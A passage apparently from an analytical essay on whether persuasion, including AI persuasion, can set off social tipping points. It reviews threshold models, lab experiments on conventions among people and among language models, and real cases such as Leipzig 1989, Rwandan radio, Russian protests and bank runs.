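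Theories stated in words leave out even more. *Zones of Knowledge and the Likelihood of Political Cascades*, which tests Kuran's theory in computer simulations, calls the original version incompletely specified. Simulating the theory required making it more precise.

A larger survey would not solve the problem. If thresholds have a standard deviation of 12 points, about 2,200 accurate answers would be enough to estimate the average threshold to within half a point. But people may not know how many others they would need to see, and those who hide their views from the police may also hide them from an interviewer. Granovetter adds that thresholds depend on the situation, so someone's threshold may differ from one riot to the next.

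Granovetter replies that economists have the same trouble with demand curves. Nobody observes how much of a product each person would buy at every price, but economists can estimate enough of this from people's characteristics and past purchases. Researchers could likewise use the order in which people adopted something as a rough guide to their thresholds, relate those thresholds to traits such as age and education, and predict what will happen in communities that haven't yet faced the choice.

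David Dozier tested a threshold model in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He estimated thresholds from 18 villages and predicted the outcome in the other five. When the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted worse than standard methods. When they explained more than half, it predicted far better, and many of its predictions were close to 100% accurate. But some of the characteristics could not have been measured before adoption began, so this was not a true forecast.

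The models also claim that people's actions depend on how many others have acted, and evidence could contradict this. Max Weber, a founder of sociology, observed that people who open umbrellas when it rains are responding to the rain and not to one another. If most people would act even if no one else did, or would never act, the threshold model fails, as Granovetter accepts. An experimenter can test the claim by changing how many others people believe have acted and seeing whether they behave differently. The test would also give a rough estimate of the slope, and therefore of the multiplier, without asking people for their thresholds.

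Kuran instead defends the theory by arguing that it explains why the evidence is missing. People hide their opposition before a revolution and afterwards exaggerate how early they turned against the old government, so historians find signs of a coming revolution that nobody could have read at the time. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) therefore expects revolutions to keep surprising people. This answer is coherent, but it means that the theory fits both a surprising revolution and a country where nothing happens.

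Kuran hoped that better surveys would narrow the gap, and pointed to work at Germany's Allensbach Institute on measuring the difference between private and public opinion. But publishing a forecast that a country was close to revolution might start one, or might lead the government to prevent it.

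## What have experiments on tipping points found?

In experiments, researchers can partly avoid the problem of hidden thresholds because they decide what people gain by following one another. They can put many groups in the same situation and see which ones change. Some groups tip, often at a predictable point, but much depends on whether people care which side wins.

### A planted minority

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each partner typed a name for the person. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Each then saw what the other had typed and moved on to a new partner. Nobody knew how large the group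 was or had any incentive to make the whole group agree, but every group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then had a committed minority type a different name in every round, without the other players knowing who these confederates were. In five groups the minority made up at most 21% of the group, and the new name failed in all five. Players who tried it went back to the old name, and on average only 6% were using it at the end. In the other five groups the minority made up 25% to 31%, and the new name won over most of the remaining players in all five. In one matched pair, the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

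Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely, especially when one person is 3% to 5% of a group. But the researchers had predicted a threshold of about 25% from how people played an earlier version of the game, which makes the result more convincing than if they had fitted a model afterwards.

### Why about a quarter?

Their model assumes that people use the name they have heard most often in their last 12 encounters, a rule that correctly predicted 80% of players' choices. A formula in *Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025) shows where the threshold comes from.

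If 25% of a large population always uses the new name, everyone else hears it in at least 25% of encounters. The chance that it makes up most of someone's last 12 encounters, counting half of the ties, is 3.4%. But those people then use the new name too, which raises its share of encounters to 27.6%. The chance then rises to 5.4% and the share to 29.0%, then 30.1%, and eventually the new name takes over. With a committed minority of 24%, the same process stalls when the new name reaches just under 30% of encounters, with about 7% of the other people using it at any moment.

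*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations of how group size and memory affect the tipping point. The threshold was 24.2% in every population from 1,000 to 100,000, although chance made it less sharp in small groups. Memory had a much larger effect. When simulated people remembered four encounters, a minority of slightly more than 10% could change the convention, but when they remembered 100, it took 40%.

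The threshold also changes a lot if people prefer one of the names. When the simulated people valued the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% succeeded. Centola and colleagues write that a bias towards the old name raised the threshold only marginally. But under the same rule, valuing the old name twice as much raises the threshold to about 43%.

The size of the minority needed also depends on how much time it has. In the simulations, even a minority of 50% had not converted everybody after 20 rounds, and minorities of 25% to 30% sometimes needed more than 45. Time mattered even more in the model by Shymanski and colleagues. A campaign that has to succeed before an election may therefore need a larger minority than the long-run threshold.

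### When everyone wants change and nobody moves

In Centola's game, nobody had a reason to prefer either name. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied a norm that people come to dislike. The researchers divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, mostly of 20 people, whose members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then the payoffs changed for one player after another until everyone earned more from green. The researchers told the players how this would happen. But when two paired players chose different colours, both paid a penalty. The penalty grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first to switch to green paid the most.

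The researchers calculated what share of people would have to switch before everyone else would gain by switching. If *b* is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty, this tipping threshold is ½ − ½(*b*/*p*). For example, if the gain is 40% of the maximum penalty, the threshold is 30%. Some players will switch earlier because they expect their example to speed up the change. Simulations suggested that enough players would do this to tip the group when the threshold was below about 35%, but not when it was higher.

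| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain from change, large penalty | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
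| A reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model matched the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. The researchers fitted it partly to the same data, but it still did well when they fitted it to half the conditions and used it to predict the others. It also correctly predicted the outcome in all of Centola's groups. The 35% cut-off is less certain, since none of the fixed thresholds lay between 30% and 43%.

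The societies that failed to tip are more informative about persuasion than those that tipped. In the first condition, private preferences turned completely against blue, and everyone knew this was happening. Yet the share of players choosing green never passed 20%, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary by the same researchers. A persuader who had changed everyone's preferences in these societies would therefore have changed few people's behaviour.

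When players could choose the penalty, they made things worse. Those who still liked blue began by setting it high, and many who wanted green then raised it too, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Most of the people who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even where the change succeeded.

What people knew about one another made a large difference at the same threshold of 43%. Nine of the 12 societies that had a poll or extra public information changed, or ten by the count in the later summary. Faster feedback did not help. It reduced attempts to start a change, probably because players saw sooner that most others were sticking to blue. These results are compatible because a poll reveals what people want, which feedback on their actions may not show.

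### When the choice marks a side

Andreoni's players all ended up wanting the same colour, but in politics people often start with a loyalty. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, by Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, tested the effect of such loyalties in an experiment run around the 2020 American presidential election. It had 68 groups of about 12 people, and each group contained only Democrats or only Republicans, though the players did not know this. Random pairs earned 200 points for choosing the same option and 50 for choosing different ones, with 100 points worth a dollar.

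Once a group had settled on an option, the researchers offered half its members 350 points for choosing the other one, whatever their partner chose. The rest kept their original payoffs. The buttons showed the symbols @ and # in some groups, and pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden in the others. The pictures did not change the payoffs.

| Share choosing the new option at the end | Neutral symbols | Political pictures |
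|---|---|---|
| People paid to switch | 94% | 66% |
| Everyone else | 76% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the players the researchers paid, achieving 69% of the further spread that was possible. With political pictures, the same estimate was slightly below zero, but not reliably different from it. Paid players who had switched made up about a third of each politically labelled group, more than the quarter that was enough in Centola's game. But most of the others didn't switch, and the two camps kept choosing differently and losing money until the experiment ended.

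Some loyalty to the old option could have formed during the game, because the politically labelled groups settled on their first choice much faster. The researchers found some evidence of this, but more evidence that existing loyalties were the main cause. Players who felt more strongly about the two parties were less likely to switch when the buttons showed the candidates, but not when they showed symbols. The election result made no detectable difference, and Republican groups kept choosing Trump after the networks had called the race for Biden.

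The researchers recruited people who liked one candidate and disliked the other, so the effect would probably be weaker among less committed voters. But clicking on a picture in private is a very small act of disloyalty.

### When people differ in other ways

Differences other than loyalty can also stop a change from spreading. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr used mathematical models and simulations to study campaigns against female genital cutting. Families in their models want to do what other families do, partly because it affects whom their children can marry, but they differ in how much they value the practice for its own sake.

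A campaign can stall if it wins over only the families who are easiest to persuade. Suppose that 30 of 100 families would give up the practice once 10% had done so, and the other 70 would wait for 50%. A campaign that persuades the 30 easiest families stops there, because the rest are still waiting for 50%. If the campaign had instead persuaded 30 families chosen at random, about nine would be easy and 21 hard. The remaining 21 easy families would then follow, bringing the total to 51, and the other 49 would follow them.

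Both campaigns persuaded the same number of people, so that number alone is not enough to predict how far a change will spread. This matters for estimates of AI persuasion because the people an AI moves to act may be those who needed the least persuading, like most of the signers in the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues.

Targeting families at random is not a reliable solution, because the families most attached to the practice are also the least likely to respond to any campaign. Efferson and colleagues cite a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities that found this pattern. When they added it to their model, the size of the campaign and the choice of families had little effect on how far the change spread beyond the people the campaign had convinced. The spread depended mostly on what people thought before the campaign.

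A few circles of like-minded people may help a small campaign gain a foothold, but strong separation between circles usually stops the change from spreading from one to the next. If two groups define themselves against each other, one may keep a practice because the other has dropped it. In 1956 a council of local male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya, whom many regarded as puppets of the colonial authorities, banned female genital cutting. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut one another with razor blades.

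These results come from models, and the researchers chose which differences to include. But the results fit what is known about cutting itself. Families seem to influence one another, yet studies have found little evidence that abandonment spreads.

### From 0.3% to 40%

Published estimates of the size of the minority that can change a society differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because they measure different things, though popular accounts often quote a single figure.

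| Estimate | Kind of evidence | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Historical accounts | The smallest minorities linked to linguistic, political or social change |
| 10% | Theory | Simulated people who choose at random among the names they have heard |
| 24% | Theory | Simulated people who use the commonest name in their last 12 encounters |
| 21% to 25% | Laboratory | Planted minorities in the naming game |
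| 30% to 40% | Historical and qualitative accounts | Women's share of leadership positions before conventions about gender change |

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) lists both the 0.3% and the 30% to 40% figures among real-world accounts. Even an accurate count of the activists in a successful movement does not show how likely a minority of that size would be to succeed elsewhere. The activists may be a small fraction of the people who already agreed with them, and other causes, such as a war or a new law, may have helped. Small movements that failed are also easier to forget.

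The laboratory figure is narrower, the size of a committed minority among people who don't mind which name they use. Andreoni's 35% is the share of people who must switch before the others gain by following, and that experiment had no planted minority.

Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed 39 studies and found average tipping points of 24% in models and 27% in empirical work, within a range from 10% to 43%. These averages include only cases in which a minority view became the majority view, so they describe how large the minority was when tipping occurred and leave out populations that never tipped. Treating 25% as enough to guarantee change in a society would ignore all of Ehret's politically labelled groups.

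### Tipping among language models

Researchers have repeated the naming game with AI systems in place of people. In 2025 Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed that populations of language models form shared conventions and that a committed minority can overturn them, as Shymanski and colleagues report. Flint and colleagues then measured how large the minority has to be for different pairs of conventions. They used four freely available models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek, all much smaller than the strongest current systems. In each encounter, two copies of a model used a record of their recent encounters to pick a word from a list, each trying to match the other's choice.

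The size of the committed minority needed to change a convention depended on which word was established and which word the minority promoted. For one pair of words in the DeepSeek population, a committed group of 3% could replace the first with the second, but replacing the second with the first took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. One convention gave way to another without any committed group, and no group of any size could bring about the reverse change. The Llama population, made of copies of Meta's model, never settled on one word from some pairs because neither word could fully take over or stay in place.

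These figures come from a mathematical approximation for very large populations, which matched the thresholds in direct simulations. In small populations, the threshold varied with group size and from run to run. The threshold also varied between models, so a figure measured with one company's system is a poor guide to the threshold in a population running on another.

The asymmetry arises because a population of identical models collectively leans towards some words. Centola and colleagues avoided this in their experiment with people by choosing names that earlier groups had found about equally natural. When they simulated unequal preferences, the threshold also differed by direction. It was below 10% one way and, by the calculation above, about 43% the other. The threshold from their experiment therefore applies when people favour neither option, and pushing people towards something they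 already lean to should take a much smaller minority than pushing them away from it. It is unknown how uneven real human conventions are. Different people's leanings may partly cancel out, whereas copies of one model share the same leanings.

### What carries over to politics

The groups in these experiments tipped under fairly special conditions. People gained by matching others, saw what others chose, and met them repeatedly. They either had no loyalty to the old option or had all come to prefer the new one. In Centola's game, the minority never switched, the other players could not tell who was in it, and nobody was equally committed to the old option.

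The last condition affects how large the minority must be. If 30% of a large population were as committed to the old name as the minority was to the new one, then by the same formula the minority would need slightly more than 30%, and it would win over only the roughly 40% who were committed to neither. A committed minority therefore can't tip the population against a larger group that is equally committed to the other side.

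Nobody has measured these conditions for particular political questions, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Choice | Do people gain by matching others? | Can others see the choice? | Are most people free of prior loyalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for a president by secret ballot | Little | No | No |
| Private opinion on universal basic income | Little | Rarely | Mostly |
| Publicly supporting affirmative action | Somewhat | Yes | No |
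| Choosing between similar candidates to beat a common opponent | Yes | Through polls | Partly |
| Protesting against a government most people privately oppose | Yes, because crowds are safer | Yes | Mostly |

The well-known partisan contests meet almost none of these conditions. Affirmative action, meaning policies that favour members of disadvantaged groups in areas such as hiring, shows why being visible is not enough. Everall and colleagues describe a survey in which 4,086 Americans reported what share of others would have to support affirmative action before they would support it themselves. Many would support it whatever others did, and many would not support it even if almost everyone else did. That leaves few people whose support depends on how many others support it, and a cascade needs such people to spread.

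Basic income is close to the opposite case, since most people have no firm view on it, but they gain nothing from matching their private opinions to anyone else's. The naming game's results would not apply well to it unless the issue had a public side, such as a movement people could join.

Persuasion also doesn't produce the kind of minority these experiments relied on, one that holds firm whatever others do. Even if every adult had an open conversation as persuasive as the one on basic income, fewer than 25% would change sides, and most of that shift would probably fade within a month. Existing supporters could add to the minority, but only if they held firm too. People persuaded by a chatbot are more like the converts in Centola's groups that failed to tip, who changed for a while and then changed back.

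Wyse and colleagues nevertheless apply the naming game directly to politics, in a model of public opinion on climate change that treats support for climate action as the new name. They describe their results as qualitative, and they chose parameter values that made opinion tip in about half of the simulations, so the tipping is an assumption rather than a forecast.

The protest case meets the most conditions, and it resembles Andreoni's societies more closely than Centola's. In both the protest case and Andreoni's societies, most people want the change but fear the penalty for going first. A poll made more difference in those societies than a reward for leaders. But the players faced a fixed penalty and had no opponent, while a government can raise the penalty, ban the poll or arrest the people who go first.

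## Has persuasion ever set off a sudden change in a real society?

No one has documented a case in which persuasion alone set off a sudden change in a stable society. But in several cases a message or a crowd changed what people expected of others, or of the state, and behaviour then changed quickly. Researchers can estimate how much the message contributed in only a few of these cases, mostly those where geography or a random draw decided who received it.

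### Leipzig in 1989

East Germany comes closest to the pattern in the threshold models. In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt, which the government crushed, and there were no more mass demonstrations for 36 years. On 4 September 1989 around 1,200 people gathered at a church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). From 25 September people marched on 13 consecutive Mondays, as Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell three days later. Turnout had risen about 250-fold in nine weeks, nearly doubling each week on average.

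Nobody directed this growth. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) reports that no group organised the gathering of thousands on 9 October, and that the government did not attack it. People could gather without an organiser because everyone knew the time and place.

Kuran attributes the growth to preference falsification, arguing that people had hidden their opposition and that each larger crowd made it safer for others to reveal theirs. This would also explain why the revolution surprised the people who made it. Kuran's 1991 article *Now Out of Never* reports a poll taken a few months after the Wall fell, in which only 5% of East Germans said they had expected such a revolution a year earlier, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

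Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, offers a different mechanism. The paper argues that the 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 revealed to the public what many individuals had privately learned about the regime, and that the marches faded once they had little left to reveal. In this theory, a crowd matters when it is larger than people expected, and ordinary citizens matter more than known radicals because people already expect radicals to march.

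Turnout figures alone can't show which mechanism drove the protests, or how much each contributed. Events outside Leipzig were making protest less dangerous for everyone at once. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms suggested that Soviet troops would not rescue the government as they had in 1953, and Hungary had opened its border to the West, so thousands of East Germans were leaving. People who respond to the same news can fill a square without influencing one another, like Weber's people opening umbrellas in the rain. Steady weekly growth fits people influencing one another better than it fits a single shock, but encouraging news also arrived week by week.

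Surveying participants has not settled the matter. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Opp concludes that protesters overestimated their influence and that this helped them to act. Lohmann objects that everyone knew by the time of the survey that the protests had succeeded, so people may have misremembered what they had believed.

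Lohmann also shows that people could protest without any such illusion. In one model, ten people can overturn a regime if at least three of them revolt. Each has a private cost of taking part, between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the regime falls. A person revolts if the chance of being the decisive third participant is greater than the cost. Three patterns of behaviour fit these rules: nobody revolts, each person revolts with a probability of 3.6%, or each revolts with a probability of 28.2%. The revolt succeeds less than 1% of the time in the second pattern and about 57% of the time in the third.

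If everyone overestimated their influence by 10%, the 28.2% would rise only to 29.7%, and nobody revolting would still be a possible outcome. In this model, telling people that their participation matters slightly more would therefore achieve little, but convincing them that others were ready to join could take the same ten people from no revolt to a likely success.

East Germans had also had a rival source of news for decades, since most of them could watch West German television. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) reports that Crabtree and colleagues found no link between the availability of West German television in an area and the number of protests there. This finding counts against the idea that televised persuasion determined who rebelled, but it can't exclude an effect that began in places with reception and spread to those without.

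### Radio and killing in Rwanda

The best measurement of mass persuasion spreading beyond its audience comes from the Rwandan genocide. Extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government in April 1994 and set out to kill the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis were dead by July. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) studied RTLM, a popular radio station that called for the killing.

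Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge could block the station's signal in one village but not in the next. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages in the same small administrative area, allowing for their altitude and distance from a transmitter, so that the remaining differences in reception were close to random. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, which was about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by individuals.

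Increasing a village's RTLM coverage by one standard deviation raised participation in the Rwandan genocide by 12% to 13%. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, a tenth of the total. Radio Rwanda, the government station, broadcast much less incitement, and its reception had no detectable effect, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered, not just access to a radio.

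Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres could hear the station, but reception 10 to 20 kilometres away made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station drew about 22,000 people into militia violence, 6,000 through direct exposure and 16,000 through this spillover, which implies a social multiplier of about 3.7. Individual violence showed no spillover, so the multiplier for all violence was only about 1.5.

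The data also contain weak evidence of a tipping point. Militia violence did not increase with coverage when coverage was low, but it rose sharply once coverage passed a critical level. However, the margins of error are wide, and there was no such jump in individual violence.

The political scientist Scott Straus's interviews with perpetrators suggest that radio convinced some local leaders and aggressive young men, who then recruited others in their communities in person. Most of the perpetrators told Straus that radio was not the main reason they had joined the violence. The Erie County election studies of the 1940s found a similar two-step pattern, in which the media influenced a few active people, who then influenced their neighbours.

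Danning doubts that reception is a good measure of listening. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population had reception. Research elsewhere in Africa found that people carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets, so someone from a village with a poor signal could still have heard the station. Danning also found that Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model predicted participation in villages held back from the analysis just as well without reception as with it.

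The prediction test is weaker than it may seem, because a station that caused a tenth of participation would explain little of the large differences between villages. Random errors in measuring who listened would also usually make an effect look smaller. A more serious worry is that errors in the reception estimates might be related to terrain and where people chose to live, which could create a false effect. Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no link between reception and the level of killing when she compared larger districts.

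Some of the multiplier of 3.7 may also reflect killers travelling between villages instead of recruitment. The courts tried people where they had committed their crimes, as Danning points out, and RTLM sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims. If militia members who heard the station travelled to the next village to kill, the figures would show a spillover even if nobody there had joined them.

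The station probably changed more than opinion. It made clear that the government would not punish killers, that killers could take their victims' property, and that the government would treat Hutus who refused to take part as enemies. The army and militias made the threat credible by killing thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. The same words from a persuader without armed force would probably have had much less effect. The state was also already organising the killing, so the station added to a campaign under way rather than tipping a peaceful society into violence.

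### A social network and protest in Russia

Messages can also raise participation by helping people who already share a view to act together. In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, estimated how much VK, Russia's dominant social network, contributed to the protests.

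Cities with many VK users differ from other cities in ways that might also affect protest, so the researchers used an accident in the network's history. Pavel Durov founded VK while studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and its early users were mostly fellow students, who then brought in friends from home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years later had more VK users. The researchers compared these cities with cities that had sent students a few years earlier or later.

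A 10% increase in the number of VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by about 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. Where VK was more common, support for the government was higher and fewer people said just before the protests that they were ready to join one, so the network did not increase protests by turning people against the government. Cities whose users were more evenly divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, as one would expect if people needed a shared place to make plans.

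VK had made people in these cities slightly less willing to protest on average, yet more of them did, so a survey of opinion would have wrongly suggested that VK reduced protest. But the study's design can't show that protesters influenced one another. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *Protests as Strategic Games* that such studies combine the effects of learning when and where a protest is, learning something about the country, and learning how many others will go.

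### Correcting a belief in Saudi Arabia

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott ran a field experiment in Saudi Arabia that isolated the effect of learning what others think. At the time, husbands usually had the final say over whether their wives could work outside the home. The researchers recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh and asked them in private whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% said yes, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed.

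The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who had learned the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Four months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The share who had such a job did not clearly rise.

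One true sentence about other people's views therefore changed a consequential private decision, without any argument about whether women should work. *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) did not measure whether the men passed the news on or whether their neighbours' wives also looked for jobs, so the experiment can't show a cascade. The men had also seen the others answering in the same room, which gave them good reason to trust the figure.

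Americans similarly underestimate support for climate policy. About 67% support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but the average guess is 37% (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026, *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*). Correcting a large misperception does not necessarily cause a sudden change. An American who privately supports a carbon tax risks little by voting for it, so learning that others agree removes less of an obstacle than it did for Saudi husbands, who had reason to fear their neighbours' disapproval.

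### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

In the threshold models, people who learn that more others will act become more willing to act themselves. An experiment in Hong Kong found that they became less willing. Hong Kong's democracy movement held a march every 1 July. In 2003 about 500,000 people marched, and the government withdrew a national security bill.

A week before the 2016 march, Cantoni and colleagues asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought were planning to. They paid students for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, which was 17%. Two weeks later they asked everyone whether they had gone.

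The news raised expectations by 4.5 percentage points among students who had guessed too low and lowered them by 9.5 points among those who had guessed too high. The table shows how many students in each group marched, calculated from the published percentages.

| Earlier guess | Not told the figure | Told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

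Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. On average, raising a student's estimate of turnout among fellow students by one percentage point lowered that student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 percentage points.

This is the opposite of a cascade, because the slope of F, in the notation used earlier, was about −0.55 instead of positive. If a campaign persuaded 100 more students to go and everyone else learned of it, about 55 others would stay at home, about 30 of them would then change their minds again, and so on. The social multiplier would be 1/(1 + 0.55), or about 0.65, so the campaign would gain only about 65 marchers. Exaggerating the size of the march to attract people could have made it smaller.

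The estimate depends on just 37 marchers. Only one of the 113 students who guessed high and were not told the figure marched, and that one case affects the estimate a great deal. Still, the effect appeared separately in both groups, and tests suited to small numbers gave similar results. Attendance was self-reported, but students in the same study readily admitted to riskier opinions, such as support for independence. Students trying to please the researchers would have reported following the crowd, the opposite of what the study found.

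Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Once enough people are going to a march to impress the government, each extra person matters less. Students also believed that the police were more likely to crack down on a larger march. Going to a small march is also a stronger sign of commitment, and those who joined after learning that turnout would be lower had more radical friends to impress.

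Lohmann's ten-person model can produce the same reversal. When nobody is likely to revolt, expecting that others might join makes each person more willing, because it makes reaching the three people needed more likely. Once each of the others has more than about a 22% chance of revolting, a further increase makes any one person less likely to be needed. People could therefore encourage one another to join early in a movement, then later stay out because they expect others to act.

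Whether a larger crowd attracts or deters protesters may also depend on the government. Hong Kong tolerated small marches in 2016, so a larger one could increase the danger. In most of Eastern Europe before 1989, any protest was illegal and people expected the state to respond, so a larger crowd mainly reduced each person's chance of arrest. Cantoni and colleagues therefore expect crowds to attract people in single confrontations that will either topple a regime or end in defeat, and to deter some people in long movements where protest is partly free. Hong Kong had changed by June 2019, when a march against a bill allowing extradition to mainland China drew about two million people by the organisers' count, more than a quarter of the population.

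Getting people to attend one march can still have lasting effects if their peers are encouraged to go too. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one march. These students were more likely to attend another march a year later, though their political beliefs had not changed. The later published version found this effect only when enough of a student's classmates had also received the incentive, which fits the theory of complex contagion.

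### A run on a bank

A bank run gives people a much stronger reason to follow others than a march does. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If enough customers withdraw their money, the rest may lose theirs, so it makes sense to rush to withdraw on hearing a rumour that others are doing so, even if the rumour is false. Deposit insurance removes this incentive for small accounts.

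At Silicon Valley Bank, about 94% of deposits were above the insured limit, and many belonged to technology companies with the same investors. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise money. Investors warned the companies they had funded, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, around a quarter of all deposits. Customers asked to withdraw another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

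J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues, in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), examined whether Twitter had worsened the crisis. Banks discussed more on Twitter before the crisis lost more of their stock market value during it, even among banks with similar losses and uninsured deposits. Hour by hour, more tweets about a bank predicted further falls in its share price, especially tweets by people in the start-up community, many of whom were probably depositors. But falling share prices don't show how much money depositors withdrew, and people may have tweeted more about banks that were already in trouble.

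In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner use payments between banks to identify 22 American banks that suffered a run in March 2023, only two of which failed. Large institutions made most of the withdrawals, not crowds of small savers. Weak banks were more likely to suffer runs, but many equally weak banks did not, which suggests that depositors' expectations of one another also mattered.

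Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, so its collapse does not show that a false story could bring down a sound bank. A closer test came in May 2019, when false WhatsApp messages claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to fail. Customers queued at some branches to empty their safe deposit boxes, but the bank survived.

AI makes such messages cheaper to produce and vary. In February 2025 the British groups Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper published a test in which they used AI to write false stories and jokes suggesting that a bank's customers could lose their money. They showed the material to 500 people in Britain. Afterward, about a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said they were somewhat likely to. The groups estimated that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

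That estimate is probably far too high, because nobody in the test had to move any money. People who say they would act often don't, and a real customer could check the bank's reply, read the news or remember that the account is insured, since most people's savings are below the insured limit. The danger is greater where a few large depositors talk to one another, as they did in California, and a persuader would need to convince only those few. Even then, the story would have to be believable, as it would be if the bank had well-known losses.

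### The cascades that nobody remembers

Choosing cases like these makes cascades look more common and more predictable than they are. Cantoni and colleagues note that researchers have usually studied political movements only after the movements became large and successful. East Germany's 1953 revolt failed, although it involved more people than the largest Leipzig march. In the spring of 1989, around a million people demonstrated in Beijing, and the army crushed the movement five months before the Berlin Wall fell.

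Suppose 1,000 towns hold protests and five of the protests become uprisings. A historian studies those five, finds that in each one online groups had spread calls to join, and concludes that the groups caused the uprisings. But if such groups were also active in 600 of the other towns, fewer than 1% of the towns with a group had an uprising. The historian could not learn this by studying only the five uprisings.

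Online sharing offers a rare chance to count the cascades that failed to grow. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein traced how content and products spread on seven online services. The vast majority of cascades were tiny and ended within one step of the person who started them. Long chains of sharing were extremely rare.

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel et al., 2016) examined about a billion sharing events on Twitter. Well under one in a thousand items drew even 100 reposts. How widely the popular items spread depended mostly on their largest single broadcast, in which one account with many followers reached a large audience directly. Something that appears to have spread from person to person may therefore owe most of its reach to one source. This favours estimating the effects of mass AI persuasion from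 direct reach rather than contagion, at least for things that people can share with one click.

Sharing a link is easy and safe, so these counts can't be used to estimate the chance that a protest or a bank run will spread. They do show that estimating that chance from the successes alone would be misleading. The 22 bank runs of March 2023 are a better set of cases because the researchers found them in payment records, not in the headlines. Two of the 22 runs destroyed the bank, or about 9%, in an unusually dangerous month. The chance that a rumour about a randomly chosen bank would start a run must be much lower.

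Even when people influence one another, it may be impossible to predict what will succeed. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested this with a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

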